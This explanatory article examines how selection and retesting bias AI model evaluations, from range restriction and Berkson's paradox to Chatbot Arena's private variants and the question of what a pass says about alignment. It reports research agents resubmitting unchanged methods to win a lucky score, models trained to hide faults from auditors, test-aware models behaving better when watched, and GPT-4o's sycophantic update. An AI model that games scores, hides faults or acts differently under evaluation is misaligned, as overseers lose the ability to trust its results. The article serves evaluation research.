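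In the invented example, the correlation between the gate score *S* and a fresh score *Y* on a similar test is 0.69 across all runs, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. It falls to 0.42 among runs that survive a pass mark of 75, and to 0.36 with a mark of 80. The test is equally accurate in all three cases, but removing the low scorers leaves runs with similar gate scores. Those smaller differences account for less of the variation in later scores, while the noise in those scores is as large as ever. Psychologists call this range restriction. A developer who sees the 0.36 might scrap the gate as a poor predictor and let in the bad models it had been screening out.

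Universities have had this problem for much longer, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who got in. Admission test scores at the Hamburg medical school correlated at only 0.13 with later success among the selected students, according to *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*. Correcting for range restriction gave an estimate of 0.31 for all applicants.

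The simplest correction, named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike, needs the correlation among the survivors, *r*, and the ratio *u* of the sd of gate scores among all candidates to the sd among survivors:

corrected correlation = *ur* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

In the invented example with a mark of 75, *r* is 0.42 and *u* is about 2.05, and the formula recovers 0.69. It requires the failed models' gate scores but not their later results, which is another reason to keep the gate scores. It also assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and that this score alone decided which models passed. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a university that admitted the top 20% of applicants, chosen partly on a second score, and the formula's estimates were about 0.10 too low on average. A more complex version that accounts for the second score was almost exactly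 right.

People can also blame range restriction for a low correlation when the test itself is bad. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a doctoral programme at Vanderbilt University that collected scores on the GRE, an American admission test, but didn't use them to choose students. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile but still didn't predict success in the programme. A developer should therefore check how narrow the range of its survivors' scores is before blaming range restriction for a low correlation.

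### False trade-offs between capability and safety

Selection can create a pattern in which the more capable released models are less safe, even if capability and safety are unrelated among all the models trained. People who notice this pattern sometimes conclude that developers must give up some of one to get the other.

Suppose each model gets 1, 2 or 3 points for capability and 1, 2 or 3 for safety, and all nine combinations are equally common. There is no trade-off, because models at every level of capability average 2 for safety. If the developer releases only models with a total of at least 4, the released models with a capability of 1 all have a safety score of 3. Those with a capability of 2 average 2.5 for safety, and those with a capability of 3 average 2. Anyone looking only at released models would see average safety fall as capability rises.

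Selecting for a high total of two scores can create a strong negative correlation between them, an effect called Berkson's paradox. In one simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, two scores had a correlation of 0.01 among 1,000 applicants, but −0.71 among the 20% with the highest totals.

Berkson's paradox resembles range restriction, but Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) distinguish the two in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*. Range restriction weakens a correlation because the survivors are too similar, whereas Berkson's paradox can create or reverse one even when the survivors cover nearly the full range, because candidates who are weak in one respect get in only if they are strong in another. Among 540 NBA players in 2018, for example, height didn't predict success, although the players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Shorter players had to be exceptionally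 good at everything else to get into the league. In the paper's simulations of university admissions, rejecting only 5% of applicants was enough to produce a false correlation. For two independent, normally distributed scores of equal weight, that correlation would be about −0.1, so a lenient cutoff does much less damage than a strict one here too.

Whether a gate creates a false trade-off depends on its rule. If the developer above had required at least 2 points for capability and at least 2 for safety, four combinations would have passed, with no false trade-off among them, because separate pass marks leave independent traits independent. A false trade-off appears when a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, as when a committee overlooks a small safety problem in an unusually useful model. If the models that such a committee passes show no relationship between capability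 and safety, the two were probably positively correlated among all the candidates.

The choice of models reversed a correlation in at least one AI case, though Berkson's paradox may not be the reason. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) used a public leaderboard to compare language models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with their scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The correlation was −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models and about +0.5 among all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mostly to differences in model size. But when they adjusted for size, the correlation was still −0.63 among the 188 models and +0.32 across the models whose size they knew, so something else about the 188 probably matters too. Those 188 models had detailed published scores, which isn't the same as passing a gate but may be related to how good or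 well known a model was.

There may still be a real trade-off between capability and safety, but finding it requires looking at the models that failed as well as those that passed. OpenAI's description of a tension between persistence and staying within scope is less subject to survivorship bias than a chart of released models would be, because it came from people who had seen the results of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't pass.

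## Picking the best of many attempts

Developers often train several models and release only the one with the top score, instead of keeping every model that reaches a fixed pass mark. Each additional run then raises the released model's expected score, even if the training recipe never improves. With a fixed pass mark, additional runs produce more survivors but don't change their average score.

### How far the top score exceeds the truth

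When two models have the same true score and independent noise, the higher of their measured scores equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the higher score exceeds the true score by half the gap on average. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Its average absolute size is about 0.80 times that, or 1.13σ, so the higher score exceeds the true score by about 0.56σ on average.

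If *F*(*x*) is the chance that a single score falls below *x*, then all *N* scores fall below *x* with probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. This is smaller than *F*(*x*), so the top score is more likely than any single score to exceed *x*. For equally good models with normal noise, the top score is too high by an average of 1.54σ when *N* is 10 and 1.87σ when *N* is 20. The excess keeps growing with *N*, but doubling *N* from 10 to 20 adds only a third of a standard deviation.

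Most runs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. The table uses the test's reliability to split the lead into a real part and a part due to noise in the running example, where the standard deviation is 6 for true scores and 4 for noise.

| Runs trained | Top score's lead over the mean | Genuine part | Luck | Luck if all runs were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
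| 10 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 7.5 |

Luck matters most when the runs are equally good, because nothing else can then decide the winner. Choosing among near-identical versions of a model late in development is therefore riskier than choosing among very different ones. Luck inflates the winning score less on a longer test. With the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, the best of ten attempts would on average score 1.1 to 2.8 points too high.

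### Testing again until the model passes

A developer can also keep retesting one model until it passes. If the model passes a single test with probability *p*, it fails *k* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the running example, a model with a true score of 70 reaches the pass mark of 75 only if noise adds at least 5 points, or 1.25 standard deviations. This happens in 11% of attempts. The chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 43%.

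A model with a true score of 76 passes 60% of the time on one attempt and 99% of the time within five. The better model is therefore 5.7 times as likely to pass as the worse one on a single attempt, but only 2.3 times as likely within five, so a pass within five attempts is much weaker evidence that the model is good.

If the developer allows every run up to five attempts, the share that passes rises from 24% to 48%, and the survivors' average true score falls from 76.4 to 74.6, which is below the pass mark. Readers can't tell from a passing score how many attempts it took. When the model with a true score of 70 passes, its score averages 76.9 whether it needed one attempt or five. Readers therefore need to know how many tests the developer ran, including the failed ones.

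The extra tests are useful if the developer averages the scores. The average of five scores has noise of 1.8 points, so the model with a true score of 70 would reach 75 only 0.3% of the time. These figures assume that the noise in each attempt is independent. If every attempt uses the same questions, some of the noise repeats, and the chance of passing within five attempts is between 11% and 43%.

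If the developer instead trains five new runs and tests each one once, the chance that at least one passes is 75%, but the true scores of the models that pass still average 76.4. This is because each extra test is of a new model, so no model gets repeated chances at a lucky score.

### The private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of picking the best of many attempts in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

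*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated companies that tested private versions of their models on Arena before a launch. Companies could try several versions and publish only the best. The researchers combined data on 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers. Because Arena removed private models from the data it released, they also collected 5,864 contests themselves between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model who had made it.

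"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard shortly before the company released Llama 4, and another 16 on its leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. These counts rely on the models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong, and they cover only a short period that happened to include Meta's launch. The conference version of the paper reports that one provider tested 27 variants before publishing a single model, which took second place.

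The researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so they tried the strategy themselves. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

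Arena replied that the paper had left out the uncertainty in these scores. It gave the identical copies' scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± about 20. If these are 95% intervals, the noise in the two scores had standard deviations of about 14 and 10 points. Chance alone would then put two identical copies about 14 points apart on average, so the 15-point gap between them was ordinary.

Arena is right that the gap doesn't indicate a difference in quality, but this doesn't refute the paper's point. A company that submits two identical copies and publishes the higher score still gains about 7 points on average, entirely from noise.

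The larger models probably did differ in quality. With the same amount of noise, two equally good models would differ by 38 or more points less than 3% of the time. The company would then have good reason to prefer the higher-scoring version, and most of its lead should remain when new visitors vote.

### What the simulation and the reply disagree about

Singh and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate how much private testing could help. They drew the true scores of a company's variants from a bell curve centred on 1200 and picked the highest. With ten variants, the highest score was about 100 points above the average. In another simulation, a company whose average model was weaker outranked its competitor because it could choose from several variants while the competitor submitted only one.

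Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the bell curve arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the estimated gain depends almost entirely on that spread. Picking the best of ten variants gains 100 points only if the standard deviation is about 65 points. The scores of the two Aya-Vision-32B versions have a standard deviation of 27, including noise. With that spread, the best of ten variants would gain about 41 points and the best of twenty about 50. However, two versions are a tiny sample, and companies that try more radical changes may see larger differences between versions.

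Arena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A score based on 3,000 votes in close contests has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, or 14 points.

The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Arena's estimate concerns luck, which fades as new votes arrive. In the simulation, the variants really differ in quality, so new votes won't remove the advantage of picking the best one. Arena sees this kind of selection as a strength, since a good test should help companies find their best models. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, if the company releases the version that earned the score. But Cohere, whose research lab led the study, warns that nothing guarantees it will.

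The number of attempts matters to someone comparing companies' training methods, even if every score is accurate. A company that publishes the best of 27 variants will look better than an equally skilled company that publishes its only one. Arena says that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that the policy has been public since March 2024. Large companies develop more models, though, so they get more attempts under the same policy. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena runs it.

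In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. This would warn readers about the most extreme cases. But a company could test ten equally good variants with 3,000 votes each and gain about 10 points from luck without triggering the label. If Arena pools the 2,000 fresh votes with 3,000 earlier ones, 60% of the original gain from luck would also remain when the label is removed.

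The Cohere researchers wanted Arena to stop companies from withdrawing scores and to make them disclose every variant they test. They also suggested limiting the number of private variants, for example to three per provider. If all the variants are equally good, luck is expected to raise the best score by 2.0 standard deviations of noise with 27 variants, but by only 0.85 with three. Publishing all the scores would be more useful for studying progress, because readers could then compare companies' average variants as well as their best ones. However, Arena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models, so the variants that companies drop are left off the leaderboard.

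### Automated researchers hoping for a lucky score

AI agents can now run this kind of search themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in small language models, such as deception and excessive agreement with users. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. A shared leaderboard showed the agents which methods had scored best.

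In 26 cases, an agent tried to raise its score by resubmitting an unchanged method or model and relying on noise to produce a better result. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The paper's ranking used the best score, so an agent lost only time when an attempt failed.

The researchers looked for such behaviour after each run. A monitoring model read the full record of an agent's work, including its written reasoning, in chunks and rated each chunk from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Any rating of 4 or 5 flagged the method, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged record in full. This process identified 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, including the 26 resubmissions. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The researchers excluded the cheating cases, and none became a method they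 reported.

This kind of monitoring is useful because running the same method twice can also be good practice. A careful researcher repeats an experiment to find out whether the first result was luck and then reports the average, while an agent hoping for a lucky score keeps only the higher one. The code might look identical in both cases, but the written reasoning can reveal the agent's purpose. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more secretive agent might not write down its reason. A scoring program that averaged every result for the same method would remove the incentive without judging intentions.

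Even without cheating, the winning scores are probably too high. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem, and the researchers acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the result upwards. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be too high by about 2.65 standard deviations of the noise. The methods surely weren't equally good, so the actual bias is smaller.

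A pass/fail check inside the search can add to this. In a separate week-long experiment on the larger model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the researchers rejected models that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. Refusing more requests is an easy way to look safer, so the agents had an incentive to approach the limit. All 12 rejected models that scored above the eventual winner had failed this check. The winner passed by 0.001 on the judge's rating scale and could easily have failed if measured again.

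### Keeping one test out of the competition

Chen and colleagues used separate tests to choose the best methods and to check their main conclusions. The agents competed on three to five sets of test questions for each problem. The researchers stored the data for an additional held-out test under a separate computer account that the agents couldn't read. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out test for all ten problems. Since the researchers hadn't used the held-out scores to choose these methods, luck on the competition tests can't explain the result.

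They then used the held-out test to choose among the leading methods for further study. This meant the chosen methods' held-out scores could also be partly luck, so they needed another fresh measurement. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations for another and a judge scores the responses. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length. Because no one had selected these methods for their Petri scores, this result is better evidence of improvement than either of the earlier tests.

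A test loses this advantage once people use it to choose a model. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, guided by scores on Petri, the test that the first experiment had not used for selection. The winning model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Because the winner's score was the best of many, the real gap may be wider than 7 points.

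### When the questions stay the same

A developer who reuses the same questions many times can learn which changes happen to work on those questions and build them into later models. Because those models really do answer the old questions better, and don't just score well by luck, only new questions will expose the problem.

This can happen even if the developer never sees the questions. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a simple way to cheat like this in machine learning competitions. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will get about 59% right. They can do better by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each question. The resulting answers will be right about 71% of the time on this test, but only 50% of the time on new questions.

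Ordinary reuse of a test set has often done much less damage. For years, researchers tested image recognition systems on the same set of ImageNet pictures. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues created a new set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but systems that did better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new pictures were a little harder, rather than because the systems had adapted to the old ones, which is called overfitting.

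Training on data that resembles a test can have a larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions. Raising the Arena share of the training data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. It does show that a model can improve greatly on one test without improving much in general.

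The results from the automated researchers are more encouraging. When the agents tried to improve scores on just one test, the gains didn't generalise. When they targeted several different tests, the winning methods also worked on questions the agents had never used. The variety probably helped, because a trick that works on one set of questions is less likely to work on all of them.

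## What passing says about faults the test can miss

Luck on the tests discussed so far makes a model look somewhat better than it is. A developer may also want to know whether a model has a particular hidden fault, such as a willingness to deceive its users. A model with this fault can get a perfect score if the test never triggers it, and may get another on a similar test. How strongly a pass suggests that the fault is absent depends on how common the fault is, how often the test misses it, and how many models the developer had already discarded.

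### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned and the rest are misaligned. Aligned models pass an alignment test 90% of the time, and misaligned models fail it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are therefore misaligned, even though the test classifies 90% of all models correctly.

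Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 90% ÷ 10%, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes, the one that passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer has to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

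Passing a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are unrelated to the first test's would raise the chance that a model is aligned to 90%. But if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing one test raises the chance to about 2%.

Automated audits don't yet seem close to catching 90% of hidden faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 language models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. If an audit caught 58% of misaligned models and passed 90% of aligned ones, a pass would raise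 the chance of alignment from 10% to only 19%.

A developer could probably do better than that. Naming the exact behaviour is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. The study also can't give a false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

Rare faults are harder to catch. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without producing any. For a model that does so half as often, the chance is 77%, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher harm rate by 0.77. If the harm rates were 1% and 0.5% instead, the same result would favour the safer model by nearly 14 to 1. Kaur works for a company that sells security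 testing, but the calculation is easy to check.

Discarding models that fail doesn't help with a rare fault that every model shares. If every model trained with a recipe produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts, a 520-prompt test will eliminate 41% of them by chance. The other 59% will pass, but they will be exactly as dangerous as the ones discarded.

### Discarding models or training against the test

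A developer whose model fails can discard it or keep training it with a penalty for failing. Some alignment researchers think this choice matters a great deal. They argue that discarding leaves the developer with a random sample of the models that pass, so a passing model still has a 50% chance of being aligned, as in the first example. A penalty changes the models themselves. If a small adjustment would let any failing misaligned model pass while staying misaligned, training will probably find it. Nearly all misaligned models will then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

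Schools face the same problem. A surprise vocabulary quiz is a decent way to find out who speaks French, but if the school gives students the ten words a week earlier, it will mostly find out who memorised them.

Sheshadri and colleagues showed that training can hide a fault without removing it. They used automated questioning to get confessions from models, and trained the models to answer without revealing their hidden behaviours. Confessions became much rarer, but the models still displayed the behaviours more than the original model did. The more effective version of this training also made the models harder to audit. However, the researchers included examples of the behaviours in the training to preserve them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a developer would hide a fault by accident.

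Training against a test can also be the better choice. Suppose, in the first example, that the penalty raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless, because every model now passes. A model that passes then has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the developer discards failures. The developer therefore needs to consider how training changes both the share of aligned models and the likelihood ratio. A company also can't discard many runs if each one costs billions of dollars.

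Another objection to the 50% figure is that developers rarely draw new models at random. They look at what scored well and try something similar, as the automated researchers studied by Chen and colleagues did. This search puts less pressure on a test than training directly against it, but more than random sampling does.

How much harm a search does depends partly on how common very large errors are in the test. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that this effect is weak when the gap between the measure and the real goal follows a bell curve. If very large gaps are more common than a bell curve allows, the highest scores can come mostly from cases where the measure is badly wrong, and selecting for them can make the real outcome worse. A model that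 has found a general way around an alignment test might be one of those cases. Anthropic discusses the risks of "Goodharting" in a section of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview.

The other objection is that different training ideas succeed or fail for shared reasons. They usually come from the same people and rely on the same kinds of data and the same understanding of how models learn. If alignment is easy, many ideas will work, and if it is hard, perhaps none will. The first example assumed the developer already knew that 10% of models are aligned. In practice nobody knows this figure, and each failure is evidence about it.

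### Why the number of discarded models matters

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, 80% of the models a developer trains are aligned, and in the second, only 1% are. The test is the same as before. In the first world, 74% of models pass, and almost all of those are aligned. In the second, 10.8% pass, and most of those are misaligned models that the test missed.

If the first model passes, the developer is probably in the easy world, and the model has an 86% chance of being aligned. If instead three models fail and the fourth passes, the developer is probably in the hard world, because the chance of three failures in a row is 1.8% in the easy world and 71% in the hard one. The fourth model then has only a 21% chance of being aligned.

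| Failures before the first pass | Chance of being in the easy world | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 68% |
| 2 | 37% | 41% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |

The model that passes might be identical in every row and give the same answers, with only the discarded models differing. As the number of failures grows, the chance that the passing model is aligned approaches 8%, which is the chance someone certain of being in the hard world would assign after seeing a pass.

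An outsider who hears only about the pass can't tell which row applies. If the developer would have kept going until something passed, a passing model would have existed in either world, so learning that one exists doesn't help the outsider tell which world it is. The outsider should then put the chance of alignment at 53%, the average of the chances given a pass in the two worlds. A developer who passed on the first attempt would benefit from saying so, which is another reason to publish the number of failures.

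Extra runs did no such harm in the earlier example of a developer who trained five models and tested each one once, because the recipe's quality was known and the failures gave no further information about the survivors. Here too, the failures matter only to the extent that they are evidence about the model that passed. If the developer found a bug in the first three runs and fixed it before the fourth, those failures are weaker evidence about the fourth model, and 21% would be too pessimistic.

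### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a post whose author describes its opinions as personal, proposes a strategy that relies on finding such causes. The developer trains a model and audits it at several points, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, staff look for the cause, perhaps by reading training logs or testing earlier checkpoints. They then rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.

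The developer repeats this loop until the audits find nothing. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developer should change the plan and explain why alignment seems so difficult. After release, staff keep monitoring the model and return to the loop if they see serious warning signs. The post gives Claude 3.7 as a limited early example. Tests of partly trained versions found that the model exploited flaws in how its programming tasks were graded, and changes to the training partly fixed this.

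This strategy falls between random resampling and training against a detector. The audit results influence what the developer tries next, but they aren't used directly as a training penalty. The next model is more likely to be aligned if staff fix the real cause, but if they only remove the symptom that the audit detected, they make the audit less useful.

The post itself warns that every loop adds a little selection pressure against the audits, so a model that passes after many loops may be one the audits can't catch. The author thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed methods could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much damage, but that even a handful of loops could be too many with only two or three methods and some bad luck.

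A calculation shows how both statements could be true. Suppose the loop produces only misaligned models, and each audit misses 10% of them. If the audits' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the models pass both of two audits, and after ten loops there is a 10% chance that at least one has done so. With six audits, one model in a million passes all six, and even after 1,000 loops the chance is only 0.1%. These figures account only for luck. The risk is higher if the changes between loops gradually produce models that are better at passing.

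Passing several tests is weaker evidence that a model is good when the tests make related mistakes. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many more tests a developer then needs. In its main example, there are 100 bad models for every good one. A bad model passes any given test 30% of the time, and a good one fails it 5% of the time. The developer wants 99% of the models that pass every test to be good. If the tests' mistakes are independent, eight tests are enough, and 66% of the good models pass them all. If the tests' underlying results have a correlation of 0.3 among models of the same quality, the developer needs 74 tests. At a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 tests, and fewer than one in ten good models pass them all.

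These numbers come from a mathematical model, not a real company, but they suggest that a long list of similar audits can be much weaker than it looks. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 checkpoints, ten of them good, and requires each to pass 12 tests. If the team assumes a correlation of 0.2, it will expect about 94% of the survivors to be good, but only 62% will be if the correlation is really 0.4. To measure the correlation, the team would need to know which models are good and which are bad, and nobody knows that when the fault is hidden.

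In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist criticises a process that one developer described in a system card. The developer ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide the training. To nostalgebraist, the unstated rule seems to be to continue until the model passes enough of the evaluations and then release it. Such a rule guarantees that the released model passes, whether or not it is aligned.

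This is a strong objection to a fixed set of questions. It is weaker when auditors invent new attacks for each snapshot, because a model can't pass just by handling the old ones. But if the developer keeps correcting the model until its best auditors can't find anything, the same problem eventually returns. The number of rounds also matters, because one small correction puts far less pressure on the audits than fifty do.

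*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* points out another weakness of repeated audits, which is that an obvious fault can hide a subtler one. Auditors who know that a snapshot is too obedient to its instructions may blame this for behaviour that has another cause. That behaviour may continue after the developer fixes the obedience, which can then no longer explain it. Anthropic's post suggests introducing new kinds of audits late in the process if many loops have been necessary, which is valuable because the developer hasn't yet used these audits to decide anything.

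### A simulation of repeated selection

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection over many generations of models. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value (how much good or harm it does) and an alignment signal (how good it looks on a test). A deceptive belief does harm but looks good. Each test question activates a few beliefs, and models with better average signals leave more copies in the next generation.

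The simplest version draws the two properties of each belief from bell curves and varies the correlation between them. With no correlation, a quarter of all beliefs start out deceptive. After selection the share averages 35%, because the test removes beliefs that look bad but can't detect which of the remaining ones are harmful. The final share falls as the correlation rises, and reaches zero when the test reflects true value perfectly. Improving the test helps much more than selecting more aggressively for high scores, which makes little difference.

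Eicher then grouped the beliefs into three clusters: good beliefs that look good, roughly neutral ones, and harmful ones that look just as good as the good ones. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the harmful cluster, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across 50 simulations.

This increase is probably smaller than it sounds, because the two percentages are based on different definitions. The 10% is the share of beliefs from the harmful cluster. The 32% is the share of beliefs with a negative value and a positive signal, and by that definition some beliefs from the neutral cluster are deceptive too. If the other two clusters were initially equal in size, removing every neutral belief would raise the harmful cluster's share only from 10% to 18%. The rest of the 32% presumably comes from the wider definition, and the starting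 figure would also have been above 10% under that definition.

In later versions, models could also acquire new beliefs at random, and the test could change. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and slightly lowered the models' true value. Gradually improving the link between the test and true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Combining both changes with random new beliefs reduced that share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores.

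We can't infer from this simulation how often real developers select deceptive models. Real models don't consist of separate beliefs with fixed values, and a company picks one model for release rather than breeding a population. The result also depends on giving harmful beliefs the same average signal as good ones, which means the test can't remove them however often it is applied. The simulation is a useful example of how selection can spread a fault that the test can't detect, but the size of the effect shouldn't be applied to real systems.

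### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a model with a serious fault passed its tests. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

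For a fault that a test doesn't measure, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because models with and without the fault are equally likely to pass. The user trial may have been worse than that, because a sycophantic model could do better on it than a more honest one if people like being flattered. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's user trials also look at these ratings, so the training rewarded something very close to what the trial measured.

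OpenAI also says that the changes in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately but may have caused the problem in combination. A developer who tests ten changes separately and keeps those that pass has not tested the model that combines them.

Monitoring after release worked much better. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

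This one case can't show how often faulty models pass. Documented false passes are themselves a selected sample. Sycophancy was easy to discover because it appeared in ordinary conversations with enormous numbers of people. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances could pass the same tests and go undocumented for much longer.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is a problem when a misaligned model notices a test and behaves better than usual, but it isn't a fault in itself, because an aligned model can notice a test and behave as it would anywhere else.

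Discarding failures would then increase the share of such models. In the first example, suppose that 50 of the 900 misaligned models recognise the test and always pass, while the other 850 pass 10% of the time. The survivors are 90 aligned models, 85 misaligned models that passed by luck, and the 50 that recognised the test. The chance that a survivor is aligned falls from 50% to 40%. The 50 models make up 6% of the misaligned models before the test and 37% afterwards. A second test would remove most of the 85 lucky models, but not the 50 if they recognise that test too.

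Researchers sometimes deal with evaluation awareness by discarding the affected tests, which creates its own survivorship problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits of each model, 20 in each of 16 scenarios. The researchers drop an audit if an AI judge decides that the model recognised the test, that the setup was invalid, that the model never reached the crucial decision, or that there isn't enough evidence of what happened. They report the share of the remaining audits in which the model attempted or committed a clear violation.

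Leaving out audits in which the model recognises the test is reasonable, since good behaviour in an obvious test proves little. But the judge can only assess what the model writes and does, so an audit stays in the results if the model notices the test and gives no sign of it. Dropping audits can also make two models hard to compare. If one model recognises the most tempting scenarios and the other doesn't, researchers will end up judging them on different scenarios. Readers could check for this if researchers published how many audits they dropped for each scenario and why.

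## Comparing models just above and just below the pass mark

Developers don't always discard a model that fails an evaluation. They may train it further and test it again, and its score will usually go up. Part of that rise would have happened without the extra training, because chance had, on average, slightly lowered the failing models' first scores.

In the running example, a recipe's true scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 6, the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 4, and the pass mark is 75. The models that fail average 67.0 on the first test. If the developer retested them on new questions without any further training, they would average 67.9. If every failed model instead got remedial training that truly added 3 points, they would average 70.9 on the new test, and a developer comparing scores before and after training would report a gain of 3.9 points.

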